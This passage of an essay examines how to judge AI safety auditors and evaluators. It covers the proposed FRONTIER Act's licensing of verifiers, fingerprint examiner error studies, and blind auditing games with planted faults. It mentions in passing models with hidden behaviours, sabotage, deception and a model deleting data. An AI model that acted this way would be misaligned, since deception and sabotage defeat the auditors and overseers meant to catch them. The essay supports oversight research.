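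The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is much more detailed. It would create two kinds of outside checker. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

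Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". It would judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate, and report at least every six months. To get a licence, an applicant would have to:

- demonstrate its independence from the AI industry;
- submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them up to date;
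- describe the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors;
- satisfy a Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, that every part of the plan is adequate.

The bill does not require licence applicants to examine models with known faults and show how many they detect. The official could add such a test, because the bill's list of licensing conditions is open-ended and calls for minimum requirements for assessments. The official could also order a repeat assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. That might show that two organisations disagree, but not which is right. Each organisation would also vouch for its own qualifications in a signed statement in its report.

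The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In August, one congressman was pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But that month, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

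Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government would then know who the evaluators are, but not how often they are right. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in the rules because the evaluators would assess its models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has said it will revise the draft.

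In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for developers of the most capable models to use "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, meaning people with expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models, and proper information security. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody suitable. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing the relevant rules in August 2026.

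Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements of defined scope with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access lets evaluators see far more than outsiders can, but only a test on known cases could show how often they would notice a fault in what they see.

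### What losing a licence would measure

One clause of the FRONTIER Act does tie a verification organisation's licence to results. The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

This is closer to a performance test than anything in the accord, but it would be slow to identify a poor evaluator. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and each dangerous model that is approved has a 10% chance of causing a publicly visible failure. One organisation wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and another wrongly approves 50%. After assessing 100 models each, the first has a 95% chance of a clean record and the second a 78% chance. Few developers are large enough to need a verifier,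 so assessing 100 models could take many years.

The clause also penalises verifiers only for missing dangers, so one that found fault with every model would not lose its licence under it. Developers would choose their own verifiers, however, and would probably avoid one that strict. Verifiers would therefore face legal pressure to be cautious and commercial pressure to be lenient, and no one would measure how often they missed dangers or raised false alarms.

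Deciding whether a verifier was wrong could be difficult too. The bill calls protection adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its expected benefits outweigh that risk.

### The argument for deference

The usual case for relying on credentialed evaluators has three premises:

1. People with the right credentials are better than others at judging work in their field.
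2. Their skill carries over to judging AI.
3. No better judge is available.

The conclusion is that outsiders should accept these evaluators' verdicts.

People with credentials often do know more than lay people. A chemist can spot an unworkable synthesis that most people would believe. But someone deciding whether to defer to an expert needs to know how often the expert is right, which a comparison with lay people doesn't show. Credentials are also less useful for choosing among people who all have them. If every applicant for a licence employs staff with doctorates and ten years' experience, those facts can't show which applicant is better.

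People who are expert in a subject may be less reliable when they grade AI work than when they grade human work. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a chess master could reconstruct positions from real games much better than weaker players, but lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master's skill depended on familiar patterns, and an expert's judgment may similarly depend on patterns in human work. Correct terminology and a confident argument are reasonable signs that a person knows the subject, but a language model can produce both while making an elementary mistake.

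Judging a whole model takes several kinds of skill. A biologist may recognise dangerous instructions without knowing how to get a model to reveal them, while a machine learning researcher may have the opposite problem. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have relevant experience, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

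Whether the third premise holds depends on the task. Machines already match or beat people at finding some definite errors, though not at judging research proposals. Even where no better judge exists, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the best available judge may not be good enough. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous and an auditor wrongly flags 10% of safe models. If the auditor catches 90% of dangerous models, approval lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 0.6%. If the auditor catches half, approval lowers it to 2.8%. A regulator could reasonably rely on the first auditor's approval and demand further safeguards after the second's, but the two auditors might have identical credentials.

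### How a layperson can choose an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives and how well they answer objections;
- how many other experts agree with them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials;
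- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about experts. He argued that laypeople can judge some track records without being experts themselves, so relying on them need not be circular. Some claims require expertise when they are made but become easy to check later. Calculating the date of an eclipse takes expertise, but anyone can look up on the day to see whether the date was right. Researchers can make an auditor's verdicts checkable in the same way by planting faults in some models. Once they reveal which models they tampered with, a regulator with no technical training can count the auditor's mistakes.

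The other kinds of evidence are harder to use. A layperson who judges experts by their arguments may reward fluency, which also misleads people who judge AI answers. Agreement among experts is weak evidence unless they formed their views at least partly independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers repeat whatever he believes, so more followers add no evidence. Five auditors who rely on the same automated tool could have a similar problem. A licence is an opinion from other experts, and it can be no better than their reasons for granting it. If they looked only at a plan and a list of qualifications, the public can infer from the licence only that those looked good.

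An evaluator's interests are easier for a layperson to assess, and most of the current rules deal with them. A ban on payments that depend on results removes one reason to approve a model, but an evaluator may still approve it in the hope of being hired again.

### Whether experience teaches evaluators to judge well

Evaluators probably cite experience more than any other credential. Whether experience makes them skilled depends on what the work lets them learn. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick decisions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the signs an expert notices predict what will happen. The expert also needs long practice with prompt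 and clear feedback.

Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, but picking individual shares and long-range political forecasting don't, because they offer too little regularity to learn. Kahneman and Klein also warned against judging intuition by the expert's confidence, since people can feel sure of a coherent story that is wrong.

Evaluators of AI get some prompt feedback, but it often concerns the wrong thing:

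| Evaluator | What they may learn quickly | What they seldom learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | whether a reviewer agreed | whether a plausible answer was true |
| Specialist grader | what other graders thought | whether the work would have succeeded in use |
| Red-teamer | whether the model complied | which faults the search missed |
| Auditor | how the developer responded | whether an approved model had a hidden fault |

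Some evaluators can find out whether their judgments were right. Programmers can run the code, and raters can learn about some of their mistakes from gold items, which have known answers, if somebody tells them the results. Red-teamers get rapid practice at breaking safeguards, so their intuition about what to try next may be quite good. Their sense that they have searched enough deserves less trust, because they rarely find out what they missed.

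Auditors have the hardest time learning from their decisions. If a developer cancels a release, nobody finds out whether the model would have caused harm. If the release goes ahead and nothing happens, the auditor still can't tell whether approving it was right. If an auditor reports a fault and the developer retrains the model, later tests may look fine whether or not the warning was correct, so the auditor may count even a mistaken warning as a success.

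Kahneman and Klein retell an extreme case of misleading feedback. A doctor in the early twentieth century had a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting.

AI also changes more than most subjects. A behavior that revealed one model's deception may be absent from the next because its developer trained against it. An auditor with five years' experience may have spent most of it on models that behave quite differently from today's.

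This is less of a problem when an auditor doesn't rely on intuition. Other people can rerun a test, reread a log and check where a model deleted someone's data. In Anthropic's auditing game, the saboteurs were identifiable from behaviour that auditors could quote. Intuition has more influence on whether to investigate an odd result, how serious it is and when to stop looking, and those decisions largely determine how far an approval can be trusted.

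### Independence, access and accountability

Independence can matter more than qualifications in deciding whose verdict to accept, because a well-qualified auditor may have reasons to withhold findings. Suppose an auditor notices 90% of serious faults but leaves half of them out of the report to please the client. Readers learn of 45% of the faults, whereas they would learn of 60% from a less skilled auditor who noticed that many and reported them all.

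Access matters as well as skill, because even the most gifted auditor can't find evidence that the developer withholds. METR's staff may therefore notice more inside Anthropic than a more skilled team could by testing the public product. The FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and require them to report any important limits on what they could examine, so that readers could at least tell a thorough assessment from a narrow one.

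Accountability gives evaluators a reason to be careful. Under the bill, a verification organisation could lose its licence but would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept work where one mistake could lead to a ruinous claim. But immunity also removes a financial reason to get the verdict right, which makes the licensing process more important.

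An institution may also need somebody to make the final decision, even if that person is sometimes wrong. If a developer and its critics could argue indefinitely about each release, the side that benefits from delay would usually win. This justifies obeying an official's order to stop a release, as people obey court rulings they think are mistaken, but it isn't a reason to believe that the model is dangerous.

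Raters are a different case because developers often consult them for their preferences. When developers ask which of two condolence messages is more comforting, raters' answers count because they are among the people concerned, whether or not they have a doctorate in linguistics. Raters need to resemble the people who will use the system, and to give their own considered preferences rather than a hurried guess or an AI's answer. A rater can say which reply they prefer for its warmth, but has no special authority on whether the medical advice in it is correct.

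### How fingerprint examiners came to measure their errors

Fingerprint examiners relied on training and experience for most of the twentieth century and often told courts they were certain. In a 1999 case, an FBI examiner testified that the method itself had an error rate of zero and that any mistakes came from the people using it. But a person always uses the method, so defendants still face the risk of those mistakes.

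In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Several experienced FBI examiners agreed on the match, and so did an independent expert appointed by the court. Spanish police then identified the print as another man's. The examiners had excellent credentials, but some of them knew of the earlier conclusion when they checked it. In 2009 the US National Research Council rejected claims that fingerprint analysis has a zero error rate as scientifically implausible.

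Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and colleagues published the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). It was a "black-box" study, which measured examiners' decisions without trying to explain how they reached them. The 169 volunteers had a median of ten years' experience, and 83% were professionally certified. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair contained an imperfect print of the kind police find at crime scenes and a deliberately recorded one.

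The researchers knew the right answers because they had collected the marks from known people. To make the test difficult, they searched an FBI database of 58 million people for close but wrong matches. These are the decisions on marks that the examiners considered good enough to identify someone:

| Examiner's decision | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 3,663 | 6 |
| No match | 450 | 3,622 |
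| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

Fingerprint examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger. Five examiners made all the false matches, but 85% of examiners wrongly ruled out at least one real match. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught the false matches. In a follow-up study in 2012, 72 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again after about seven months. When retested on their earlier errors, they repeated none of the false matches but again ruled out 30% of the real matches they had wrongly ruled out before.

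These results support more deference to such an examiner's "match", which is strong evidence, than to a "no match", which is noticeably weaker. A court could not have learned this from a certificate. The results also supported having the second examiner work without knowing the first one's conclusion.

The 0.1% rate doesn't apply to every examiner or every case. The participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and they could call difficult comparisons inconclusive. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology also considered a study by the Miami-Dade police, in which about one in 24 conclusive decisions on prints from different fingers was a false match. Clerical errors may explain many of those false matches, but a clerical error in a real case could also send the wrong person to prison.

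### Proficiency tests for AI auditors

AI auditors could take a similar test, a blind auditing game. An organisation that doesn't sell audits would run it with both faulty and sound models, and publish each team's hit rate and false alarm rate. The Under Secretary could make the test a condition of a licence if the FRONTIER Act passes, and the companies that signed the accord could ask for it when they hire auditors.

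The main advantage of the test is that people who can't judge an audit could still use it to compare auditors. The results would also give auditors the clear feedback that their ordinary work lacks, though this might not improve their performance much, since training had little effect on the medical reviewers who searched for planted errors.

It would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a good team catches 90% of faulty models and a poor one 60%, independently from model to model:

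| Faulty models in the test | Pass mark | Good team passes | Poor team passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

With five faulty models, a third of poor teams would pass the test. With 20, the test would separate good teams from poor ones well, but it would also need about 20 sound models to measure false alarms. Using 40 models may be feasible. Researchers have already built 56 models with hidden behaviours to test an AI auditor. At the pace of the sabotage game described earlier, one person could examine 40 models in two working days, though subtler faults would take much longer to look for.

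A more serious objection is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Nobody knows what a dangerous fault in the next generation of models will look like, and a team could do well on the test by learning how researchers usually plant faults, so a low score would be more informative than a high one.

The results would also go out of date. A 2011 study of fingerprint examiners is still relevant because fingerprints haven't changed, but an auditor's score on last year's models may mean little. The organisers would need new models at least every year and would have to keep them secret. They would also depend on AI developers for access to the latest models, which would give the companies being audited some influence over who passes. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has already run an auditing game, might resist that influence better than a private firm.

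Audit firms might press for an easy test, because a published failure could lose them clients. The 2016 report on forensic science quotes the head of a company that sells proficiency tests as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". There are also few AI auditors so far, and a demanding test might leave too few to do the work, or favour large firms that can afford to prepare for it.

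Some of these problems are smaller if auditors don't know when they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, slips mock cases into its examiners' normal work. Hiding a whole fake model among an auditor's assignments would be difficult, but an outside body could add faulty transcripts to the thousands that an embedded evaluator reads. The evaluator's colleagues would need to know which transcripts were planted before anyone acted on them. This would measure how well evaluators notice faults during their ordinary work, but not whether they would have known where to look.

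A regulator could begin by publishing evaluation teams' scores without setting a pass mark. Developers could still hire a low-scoring team for its expertise in a particular risk, but they would have to explain the choice. After a few rounds, the regulator could check whether teams with better-qualified staff had caught more faults, and keep only the licensing requirements that predicted good results.
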